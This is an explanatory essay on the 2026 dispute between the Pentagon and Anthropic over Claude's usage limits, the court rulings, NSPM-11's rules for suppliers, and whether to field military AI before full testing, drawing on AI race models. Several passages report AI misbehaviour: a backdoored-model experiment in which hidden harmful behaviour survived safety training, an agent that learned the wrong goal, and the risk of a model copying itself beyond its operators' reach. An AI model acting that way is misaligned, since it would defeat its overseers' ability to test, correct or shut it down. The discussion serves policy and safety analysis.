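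Hegseth relied partly on a 2010 law that defines a *supply chain risk* as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael wrote the four-page justification on March 2, one business day after the announcement. In it, he described Anthropic as a "hostile party" that might disable or alter Claude during a war. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here". Since Michael was still trying to hire Anthropic, he probably did not expect the company to commit sabotage.

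The government later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. By then more than 100 business customers had contacted the company in alarm. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

The Pentagon meanwhile found alternatives, increasing the number of approved suppliers for its most classified networks from one to eight on May 1. Contractors had a harder time working out what the government wanted. In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest ones to remove Anthropic's products from their software for weapons and control systems by September 1, or risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month they learned that they could disregard the instruction for now, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*. Any contractor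 that had obeyed promptly might have replaced working software unnecessarily, while the NSA kept using Mythos throughout this period.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In California, Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the 2010 law, temporarily in March and permanently in August. She ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

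Lin also ruled that Anthropic didn't meet the definition of a supply chain risk. Congress was worried about covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. Officials hadn't explained why milder measures, such as ending their purchases of Claude, wouldn't work. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) emphasises that Lin left them free to end those purchases.

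In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the 2018 law, refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. The judges thought the financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. In the majority's view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's opinions on regulating AI.

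The courts applied different laws and emphasised different facts. Lin stressed that Anthropic couldn't alter a model after delivery, while the appeals court focused on restrictions built into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. These points can both be true, because restrictions built in before delivery can still block requests afterwards.

Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate like hardware. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the appeals court's majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These are good reasons to be careful with any supplier's model, including those of the eight approved companies, but they don't show that Anthropic was more dangerous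 than its competitors. The government needed a reason specific to Anthropic, and by August it was relying on a lack of trust in the company. The appeals court was willing to leave that judgement to Hegseth, while Lin wanted evidence for it.

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending in November.

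For now, the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of most Pentagon work. Lin's ruling removed the wider ban, which covered civilian agencies and contractors' unrelated business, though the government was expected to fight the ruling. Even if Anthropic finally wins, it might get little military business, because the Pentagon has moved most of its classified work to other companies' models, as Vincent reported.

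### Who should decide

Hegseth appeals mainly to democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president and Congress can question a secretary of war, but neither chooses the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the appeals court, accepts that a company may decline military work. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute's lawyer Joel Thayer objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

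Another argument against letting suppliers set their own restrictions is practical. If eight suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, an officer planning an operation would have to remember what each model was allowed to do. Replacing one model with another could make a planned task a breach of contract.

Anthropic argues that it knows better than its customers where Claude fails. A developer that has seen its model make mistakes can state the model's limits, just as an aircraft maker can state a maximum take-off weight without claiming a veto over air strikes. But this is mainly an argument for warning the military and sharing test results. An air force can decide to overload an aircraft in an emergency, whereas Anthropic's contract prohibited certain uses even if a commander accepted the risk.

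Anthropic has a stronger argument as a seller. A company doesn't normally have to provide a product for a use it considers unsafe or wrong, and the customer can go elsewhere. In February 2026 the Pentagon could not switch suppliers quickly, so Anthropic's refusal gave it unusual leverage. That leverage shrank as the Pentagon switched to other models.

The disagreement over the limit on autonomous weapons is largely about reliability. If testers measured how often Claude mistook a civilian car for a military vehicle, the two sides could agree on an acceptable error rate and drop the limit once a model met it.

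With surveillance, better models make the problem worse. Suppose an agency lawfully holds travel, shopping and social media records on a million Americans, and an analyst needs a day to combine one person's records into a profile. A hundred analysts would need 10,000 working days, or about 40 years, to profile everyone, so the shortage of staff protects most people's privacy. Software that did the same work in a week would remove that protection without anyone breaking or changing a law. Reliability tests cannot determine whether the government should be allowed to do this.

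"Any lawful use" also covers uses that the government permits later, so a company that accepts the clause has to trust future officials as well as present ones. Many of the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, a policy it can change without a vote in Congress. In June Trump told Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned that the update could radically change the American approach.

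### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

Trump gave the order about the directive in NSPM-11, his June memorandum on AI for national security. In the same White House document, he told agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company is able to:

- prevent the use of an AI system that American personnel depend on for their missions;
- disable or degrade it;
- materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

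Trump's instruction concerns what a supplier could do, even if the supplier never does it. A company that runs a model in its own data centre can always switch it off. To be safe, an agency would have to run the model on computers the supplier doesn't control, although the instruction's reference to contractual clauses suggests that a promise might be enough. The precaution is reasonable for any military. Anthropic's delivered models would probably have passed the second and third tests, since the company couldn't access them.

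It is less clear whether a contractual limit on use "prevents" use. Such a limit doesn't physically stop anyone, and the memorandum never mentions "any lawful use". But Trump's order to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies may apply to companies that set such limits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets the order as covering companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, and says it is widely seen as a response to the Anthropic dispute. If agencies interpret it the same way, a supplier could lose its contracts for insisting on terms that the Pentagon accepted in 2025.

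The exceptions last up to a year and can cover testing or urgent operations. Agency heads must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. An agency could use an exception to keep using a uniquely useful model made by a company that is out of favour, but it couldn't safely rely on one for a ten-year programme.

Trump also prohibited "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" with AI. The privacy group EPIC dismisses the memorandum's commitments to civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Even if agencies follow them strictly, the commitments don't address Anthropic's concern about surveillance that the law allows.

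The memorandum also does not oblige a company to sell its next model. The military could keep the version it had, but with an American lead of six to nine months, Chinese companies would soon have equally good models. Withholding upgrades is therefore a supplier's greatest power over a government that wants to stay ahead.

### Ways to depend less on one company

The government has several remedies, which solve different parts of the problem:

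| Remedy | If a supplier withdraws | Quality of the model | Who limits its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | The military switches to another | Among the best | Mostly the Pentagon, which can choose the supplier with the loosest terms |
| Commercial models on government computers | The military keeps its present version | Among the best, until newer ones appear | The Pentagon and the supplier |
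| Open-weight models on government computers | The military keeps its present version | Some months behind | The Pentagon |
| Models the government builds | There is no supplier to withdraw | Probably further behind | The Pentagon |
| Limits set by Congress | No change | No change | Congress |

Using several suppliers is the quickest remedy. If three suppliers each had a 10% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of losing all three that year would be 0.1%. The real risk is higher, because companies may depend on the same chips and data centres. A spare supplier also helps only if the military's software works with its model. The Pentagon took about six months to move most of its work off Claude. Updates from an existing supplier can be much faster. *U.S. military wants AI dominance* cites an official as saying that the Pentagon installed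 a new version of Google's Gemini within four days of its release.

Competition also weakens any limits that companies set. If seven suppliers refused to support a kind of surveillance and the eighth agreed, the Pentagon could give the work to the eighth, and the other seven would lose sales without preventing the surveillance. This suits a government that wants full control, but it means the public can't rely on companies' terms for protection.

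Running models on its own computers protects the military from a sudden shutdown. Military engineers can also retrain an open-weight model to remove unwanted refusals. But the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. A military that relied on them would give up most of the American lead and have to check them for hidden flaws.

A government-built model, which NSPM-11 allows in some cases, would give officials the most control. But agencies would have to compete with companies for researchers and chips. If a government laboratory were 12 months behind the best American companies, and Chinese companies were six to nine months behind, the government's model would be three to six months behind China's best. Government-built models make more sense for specialised jobs such as recognising submarines by sound, where the military has data that no company can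 get.

These remedies all leave the executive branch to decide which uses are acceptable. Congress could decide instead. It might, for instance, require agencies to get a warrant before using AI to combine Americans' records, or require human approval for certain kinds of attack. These limits would apply to every agency and supplier, and contracts that allow "any lawful use" would be subject to them. This would address Hegseth's objection to rules made by unelected company executives, and much of Anthropic's objection to outdated laws.

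Congress has not gone that far. The main AI provisions of its defence act for 2026 concern security, training and common standards. After Trump signed NSPM-11, Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether faster military adoption left Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. A law would be hard to enforce where agencies use AI in secret, so legislators would need inspectors with access to classified systems. Because companies release new models faster than Congress passes laws, limits on particular uses would last longer than limits on particular models.

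## The case for fielding AI before it is fully tested

Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth's general answer to such worries, which he gave officials in the Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026, was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Navy adopted the same trade-off in its AI strategy in July, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

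An AI system is *aligned* if it pursues the goals people intend. Poor alignment is different from a lack of ability. Caleb Withers and colleagues point out in CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) that if a targeting model has learned to look for the wrong things, a more capable version may just find more of them. Hegseth's instruction also covered more than alignment. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" for officials to clear away, and wanted them to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

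Hegseth offered little argument for the trade-off, but a full case for it would need four premises:

1. Rivals will field AI without waiting for thorough tests.
2. Delay costs lives or weakens deterrence.
3. Use in the field teaches things that tests cannot.
4. People can correct the failures that follow.

All four are plausible for the software that guides Ukrainian drones over their last few hundred metres, but much less so for many other military uses.

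### Whether rivals will wait

The Fox News opinion article *AI can't wait* argues that China will probably rush to field AI because it has fewer rules about responsible AI. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* says that a three-month lead in models can quickly disappear if the other side is more willing to use AI in real work.

But Chinese military writers have their own doubts about data, training and false signals, and governments have misjudged their rivals' progress before. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts how the US Air Force estimated in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".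 The United States hurried to build its own, and discovered the mistake in 1961, when it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

A rival's haste may also be partly a response to one's own. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 participants for a race of at least five rounds. In each round a player could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. The unsafe move brought a larger immediate reward but raised the player's risk of a setback after winning. Players were considerably more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so. This is modest evidence about governments, because the participants were playing a game and the researchers looked for the pattern only after the data failed to support their original hypotheses. Still, a government that announces it will accept more risk may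 give its rival a reason to do the same.

Even if China fields AI systems before fully testing them, the United States falls behind only if those systems work. For example, a Chinese targeting system that attacked decoys would not justify fielding an American one with the same fault.

### What delay costs

The strongest examples come from countries at war. By Bondar's estimate, guidance software raised the number of hits per 100 Ukrainian drones from about 15 to about 75. At that rate, an army that flew 1,000 drones a month and spent six months testing the software before using it would give up about 3,600 hits. AI can also speed up planning. A Navy program reportedly cut one submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes.

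In peacetime, the harm from delaying a system to test it depends on whether a war starts during the delay. If the chance of war is 4% a year, a six-month test has only about a 2% chance of leaving the military without the system when it needs it. Hegseth's argument therefore relies heavily on his instruction to act as if the country were at war, which treats that 2% as though it were 100%. The campaign against Iran, which began seven weeks after he signed the strategy, gave him some support. But the United States chose when to start that campaign, unlike Ukraine, which could not choose when Russia would invade.

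Flournoy (2023), a former head of policy at the Pentagon, argued that the United States must "accelerate—not slow" its adoption of responsible AI to avoid losing its military superiority in the long term. She blamed the government's difficulties partly on a shortage of technical experts. Hiring more of them would speed up adoption without reducing testing, and some could work as testers.

Fielding AI too early can weaken deterrence, as can delay. A rival holds back because it believes the defence will work. If a system rushed into service failed publicly in an exercise, the rival might conclude the defence was weaker than it had thought.

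### What the field can teach

Some failures are too rare for tests to find. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 uses. A test of 1,000 uses has less than a 10% chance of revealing it, but 100,000 uses in service would almost certainly reveal it. Real users also ask for things no tester has thought of. Hegseth wanted feedback from users "within days not years", and the Navy now measures the time from new data to a military response or adaptation.

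*The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) builds a strategy on this idea. It argues that the United States could overtake China by being quicker to learn, integrate AI and replace what doesn't work, without trying to match China's ability to mobilise its whole economy.

Learning this way requires many uses and someone who notices the mistakes. A clerk can usually see when a chatbot has filled in a supply form wrongly, but after an air strike nobody may be able to tell whether the software chose the wrong building. American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days against Iran, so an error that occurs once in 10,000 strikes would probably have happened once or twice, possibly hitting a building full of civilians. A system that warns of nuclear attack may never face a real one, so its users may have no experience of a real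 attack to learn from.

Peacetime use can also reward the wrong behaviour for years. Withers and colleagues describe an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right as before. A military model might likewise perform well until an enemy changed the conditions. This supports Hegseth's view that tests miss things, but it also means the flaw could first become apparent in battle.

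Critics of the strategy say that its metrics encourage haste. According to Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, the Pentagon judges success by the rate of adoption rather than reliability or performance. This criticism is somewhat unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of how AI affects missions.

### Errors that people can and cannot undo

Software is easier to repair than most weapons. A supplier can correct a model and send the new version to every user, sometimes within days, as with the Pentagon's update of Gemini.

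Repairing a system doesn't undo the harm it has already caused. In 1991 a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile because of a timing error in its software, and 28 American soldiers died the day before the corrected software reached the base.

Some faults may also survive attempts to correct them. Withers and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared, and then to cause harm. The models passed standard safety tests, and further safety training didn't remove the hidden behaviour. The researchers created the behaviour on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often such faults arise by accident.

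Whether people can undo an AI's error depends mostly on what happens between the model's output and its effect. CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* makes a good case for using AI widely to draft contracts, predict maintenance needs and find supply chain risks. An official can correct a badly drafted contract before signing it, and a false alarm from a maintenance model wastes a spare part. But if mechanics rely on the model and it misses a cracked engine blade, an aircraft may crash. Office software can also do permanent harm, for example by sending secret information to the wrong person.

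A mistake on a target list does no harm until somebody fires, but producing targets faster leaves officers less time to catch it. Ten officers who each work ten hours a day have six minutes per target if they review 1,000 targets a day, and little more than a minute if they review 5,000.

Withers and colleagues single out two other errors that may be impossible to reverse. A model with strong hacking skills might copy itself to outside computers, where its operators could no longer shut it down. A misaligned model that helped train its successors might pass its faults on to them.

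A simple comparison shows why one rule can't cover all these uses. Let b be the benefit of using a system for a month, t the number of months that testing takes, q the chance that testing would prevent a serious failure, and H the harm from such a failure that nobody could undo. Fielding the system at once makes sense if

bt > qH.

The figures below are illustrative, in arbitrary units, and assume two months of testing.

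| Use | b | q | H | Cost of waiting (bt) | Harm avoided (qH) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting contracts | 10 | 30% | 20 | 20 | 6 | Field now |
| Releasing weapons, in peacetime | 1 | 5% | 1,000 | 2 | 50 | Test first |
| Releasing weapons, in a war for survival | 100 | 5% | 1,000 | 200 | 50 | Field now |

The contract software is more likely to fail than the weapon, but it is still better to field early because people can undo most of the damage its failures cause. Hegseth applied the same trade-off to office work on GenAI.mil and to strikes planned with Agent Network. His claim is convincing for most office work but needs much more evidence for strikes.

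### A race in which safety costs speed

That comparison treats testing as a choice that one government makes alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI, in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

In their model, each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. If it succeeds, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

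The first case has two teams with e = 1, and neither knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If both choose the same safety level s, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s, so the team gains εs/μ. But the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, a loss of ε/2. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/2, so when μ = 1 the chance of disaster is 50%.

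If each team knows its own capability x but not its rival's, weaker teams cut more corners, and each team chooses a safety level of s = x/2. The more capable team always wins, and its capability averages 2μ/3, so its average safety is μ/3. When μ = 1, the chance of disaster rises to 67%.

If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The rival can win by choosing a level just under 0.2, and it prefers a 20% chance of success to losing. If the leader lowers its level to 0.3, the rival can win only with no safety, which guarantees disaster. So the leader chooses s = Δ, or in general s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

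These are the chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity and importance of skill | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, because no team learns that it is weak or that its rival is close behind. When each team knows only its own capability, the danger is greatest if both are weak. When both capabilities are public, the danger is greatest if the two are close, even if both are strong. More competitors usually increase the risk. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk under public information is 67% for five teams, compared with 42% for two.

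#### Adding luck

In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add luck. If two countries' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m measures how *decisive* a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a country wins 55% of the time if m = 1, 77% if m = 6 and 98% if m = 20.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a corner is more likely to change the winner. Public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, private knowledge becomes safer when m, their measure of decisiveness, reaches 6. Public knowledge helps when a country learns that it is too far behind to compete, but does harm when two countries learn that they are nearly level. Their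 example of the second case is the space race, in which the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Sputnik. That example shows a country hurrying to catch up, but it shows little of the danger, because a failed satellite launch threatened hardly anyone.

Countries can also learn whether a rival has slowed down, as well as how capable it is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that would each stop if the other did. If each takes too long to notice that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. Quick detection makes stopping safer, but it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

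#### Where the models fit badly

Several of the models' assumptions fit a race to superintelligence better than the fielding of military AI. The models have one finishing line, but a military fields a series of systems for many jobs and can overtake its rival more than once. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster harms everyone equally. If an American targeting system fails, it mostly harms American forces and the people they hit by mistake, and China may benefit. The Pentagon therefore has a stronger reason to test than their model implies. The assumption of equal harm is more realistic if the failure could start a nuclear war.

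In the model, precautions always reduce a team's score, but in practice reliability is part of what makes a weapon effective. A drone that can't tell a tank from a bus is both dangerous and ineffective. Withers and colleagues expect trust to replace ability as the main limit on military AI, which would give the advantage to whoever can field systems they can rely on. The team that builds the AI in the model also decides when to use it. In reality, a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI trains the AI and the Pentagon decides whether to put it into a weapon, so either could be careful while the other was not.

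### Spending part of a lead on tests

Under the rule s = Δ/e, a country with a large enough lead can take every precaution and still win, and the lead it needs is smaller if the two sides are less hostile. Full safety requires a lead of 1 when e = 1, but only 0.5 when e = 0.5.

Extra testing shortens the time during which the American military has a better model in use than China's. If the American lead is nine months and both militaries take equally long to field a model, three extra months of testing would cut that time to six months. The Pentagon could test every model for three extra months and still always be six months ahead. But if the lead were six months and China already fielded models three months faster than the Pentagon, the same tests would eliminate the advantage.

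Testing may also save time. If a failure would take a system out of service for a year, two months of testing save more time than they take, on average, when they lower the chance of that failure by more than two-twelfths, or about 17 percentage points.

Aschenbrenner wanted a two-year lead partly so that the United States could pause for six months and still be ahead. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that such leads will exist. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises his argument, which draws on Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. Ord expects ideas to leak even with security like that at Los Alamos, and rivals to stay close behind, leaving little time for safety work at the end. He concludes that developers shouldn't put it off until then. Militaries could likewise build test ranges and write tests before a new model arrives, without using up any of the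 lead.

A leader could also move ahead of safety research for a while and then pause. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose profits grow with their technology, while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's technology passes the level that safety research has made safe. In one kind of equilibrium, the leader races a chosen distance past that level, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up.

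The model also shows how large the danger must be before two equal firms gain from restraint. Suppose their profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced and 10% if both kept pace with safety research. Both do better at the slower pace if racing carries a yearly risk of disaster above about 10%. Even then, each may race if it expects the other to. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest technology, and militaries hide theirs more than most companies do. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China, but they didn't design the model for countries.

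There is slight evidence that people who are ahead take fewer risks. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players with a lead tended to choose the unsafe move less often, but the effect was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

The leading country can't make the whole race safe just by being careful. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model such a race and find that a hostile rival that is behind but still fairly capable may gamble on a risky technology. They also find that making a technology safer can lead countries to take more risks with it, which cancels some or all of the benefit. Better tests could have this effect if they made commanders confident enough to give AI riskier jobs.

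### The quarrel over deregulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, criticizes the broader belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it rests on three false promises.

One argument for fielding AI early is that deregulation produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so countries would be giving up permanent safety for a temporary advantage. Those figures are based on Arena ratings, and percentage differences in these ratings mean little, but better estimates also put the American lead at well under a year.

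Supporters of deregulation also promise faster innovation. At a summit in Paris in 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". Abiri answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. That is a large claim, and much of the research he draws on concerns environmental rules. One review he cites found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. This suggests that good regulation needn't hold companies back much, but not that it speeds them up. Even under clear rules, a three-month military test delays a system by three months.

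The last promise is greater national security. Abiri thinks deregulation would instead expose every country to cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then to biological weapons that are easier to make, and eventually to AI that nobody can control. These dangers come mainly from what companies release, so they are a better argument for regulating the companies than for longer tests before the Pentagon uses a model that is already on sale.

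People who favour speed see a short lead as a reason to field AI sooner. If the United States is only six months ahead, three months of testing would use up half of its lead. In the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, the team defending the strategy called technological inferiority the most dangerous risk and preferred an imperfect strategy today to a perfect one tomorrow. Both teams thought faster development was crucial but disagreed about whether rapid acceleration would make the country safer or lead to escalation.

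FPRI's idea of learning faster than China is a better reply to Abiri, because it works even if no single lead lasts. A military that improved its systems every month could stay ahead even if its rival copied each improvement within six months. But it would have to know which changes were improvements. Users could provide much of that information for a chatbot, whereas for a weapon the military would need tests quick enough to repeat with every update.

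## How military AI is tested and how it fails

The usual way of testing a weapon assumes that the weapon stays the same. A missile's designers state what it must do, such as hit a moving ship at a certain range in rough seas. In what the Pentagon calls developmental testing, engineers check the parts and then the whole missile under controlled conditions. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it against a mock enemy in conditions as close to war as safety allows. If it passes, the factory makes thousands of copies, and the results apply to all of them.

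Suppose testers run 300 trials of a missile without a failure. If the missile failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 straight successes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the testers can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. This holds only if later missiles match the tested ones and real targets resemble the test targets.

Frontier models rarely meet either condition. Suppliers replace them every few months, and a version that is better on average may be worse at a particular job. Users can also ask a model for almost anything, and doing well at summarising supply reports is little evidence of how well it ranks radar stations. Kane and Chaudhry conclude that such models make the traditional approach of "test now, deploy forever" obsolete. They cite the HalluLens benchmark to show how much reliability depends on the task. Models tested on it invented answers to between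 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from April 2025, so the figures describe models several generations old.

Testing each new version of a model takes many trials. Testers would need about 2,300 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that an update had raised the failure rate from 1% to 2%. They would also have to repeat the tests for each use of the model. The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. If 40 of those uses relied on the same model and each needed 300 trials, testing each update would take 12,000 trials. At ten minutes a trial, that is 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

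Testing AI for office work is affordable, especially since software can mark many of the answers. Testing AI for weapons is much harder, because a realistic trial may need aircraft, a test range and people trying to fool the system.

### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main rule on weapons that can act by themselves. The Pentagon issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the current public version in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

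Senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also requires a new review if a modified weapon falls outside its earlier approval because its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the countermeasures it faces are substantially different. That rule is sensible for a drone whose software changes every few years, but with a frontier model, officials would have to decide every few months whether the new version was different enough to need another review. The model's supplier may not be able to tell them exactly what has changed.

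The deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". It is unclear how often the review has constrained anyone. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or the Pentagon had granted waivers.

The definition also leaves a large gap, because it excludes a program that recommends targets to an officer who then orders the strike, even if the officer approves every recommendation after a glance. The most heated arguments about the directive concern weapons that fire by themselves, but the best-known use of frontier models in combat, in Maven, was to support human decisions. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and favours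 updating the definitions.

Trump's June order gave Hegseth until September 3 to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the public standard.

Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the short deadline. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the update would prevent friendly fire, including when AI recommends the target. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country. The ally might then close its bases or airspace to American forces, which could hurt the United States more than losing the weapon would.

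### Assurance under NSPM-11

*Assurance* means the testing and checking that give grounds to trust a system in its intended use. It is one of four pillars of NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum on AI for national security. The White House text requires AI systems to have four qualities:

| Quality | Meaning in the memorandum |
|---|---|
| Reliable | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions |
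| Robust | Keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use |
| Steerable | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue set objectives |
| Controllable | People can monitor what it does and correct it |

These definitions are useful, but they don't include thresholds. A tester still has to decide how many errors a reliable targeting system may make.

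The memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until October 3 to send standard test methods to White House officials for review, along with a joint strategy for managing the risks. Kane and Chaudhry object that Trump did not name an office responsible for assurance. He did say who should write the methods, and gave the Pentagon's part to the director of the National Security Agency. But he did not say who should apply them to a particular model or stop its deployment if the model fails.

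NSPM-11 replaced a Biden memorandum that came with a more detailed framework. According to EPIC, that framework prohibited some uses of AI, singled out others for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. The Council on Foreign Relations is more favourable to the new policy, arguing that it requires both speed and safeguards. Whether agencies can meet both requirements depends on having enough people to run the tests.

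### Fewer testers

The Pentagon's independent check on new weapons is the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff and drop any work that the law did not require, which he expected to save $300 million a year. The office kept 30 of its 126 civilian posts, 106 of which had been filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It also removed 90 of the 173 programmes on its oversight list, some because they had ended or merged and others because officials decided they no longer needed oversight.

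Even with the shorter list, each person had more to do. There were 1.6 programmes for every civilian employee before the cuts and about 2.8 afterwards, if the office added no others. Staff told the auditors that they had to oversee weapons outside their expertise, which raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the changes streamlined some processes. But a halted support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

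The Pentagon's fastest purchases get the least oversight. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff worried that the armed services might use this route to avoid some tests.

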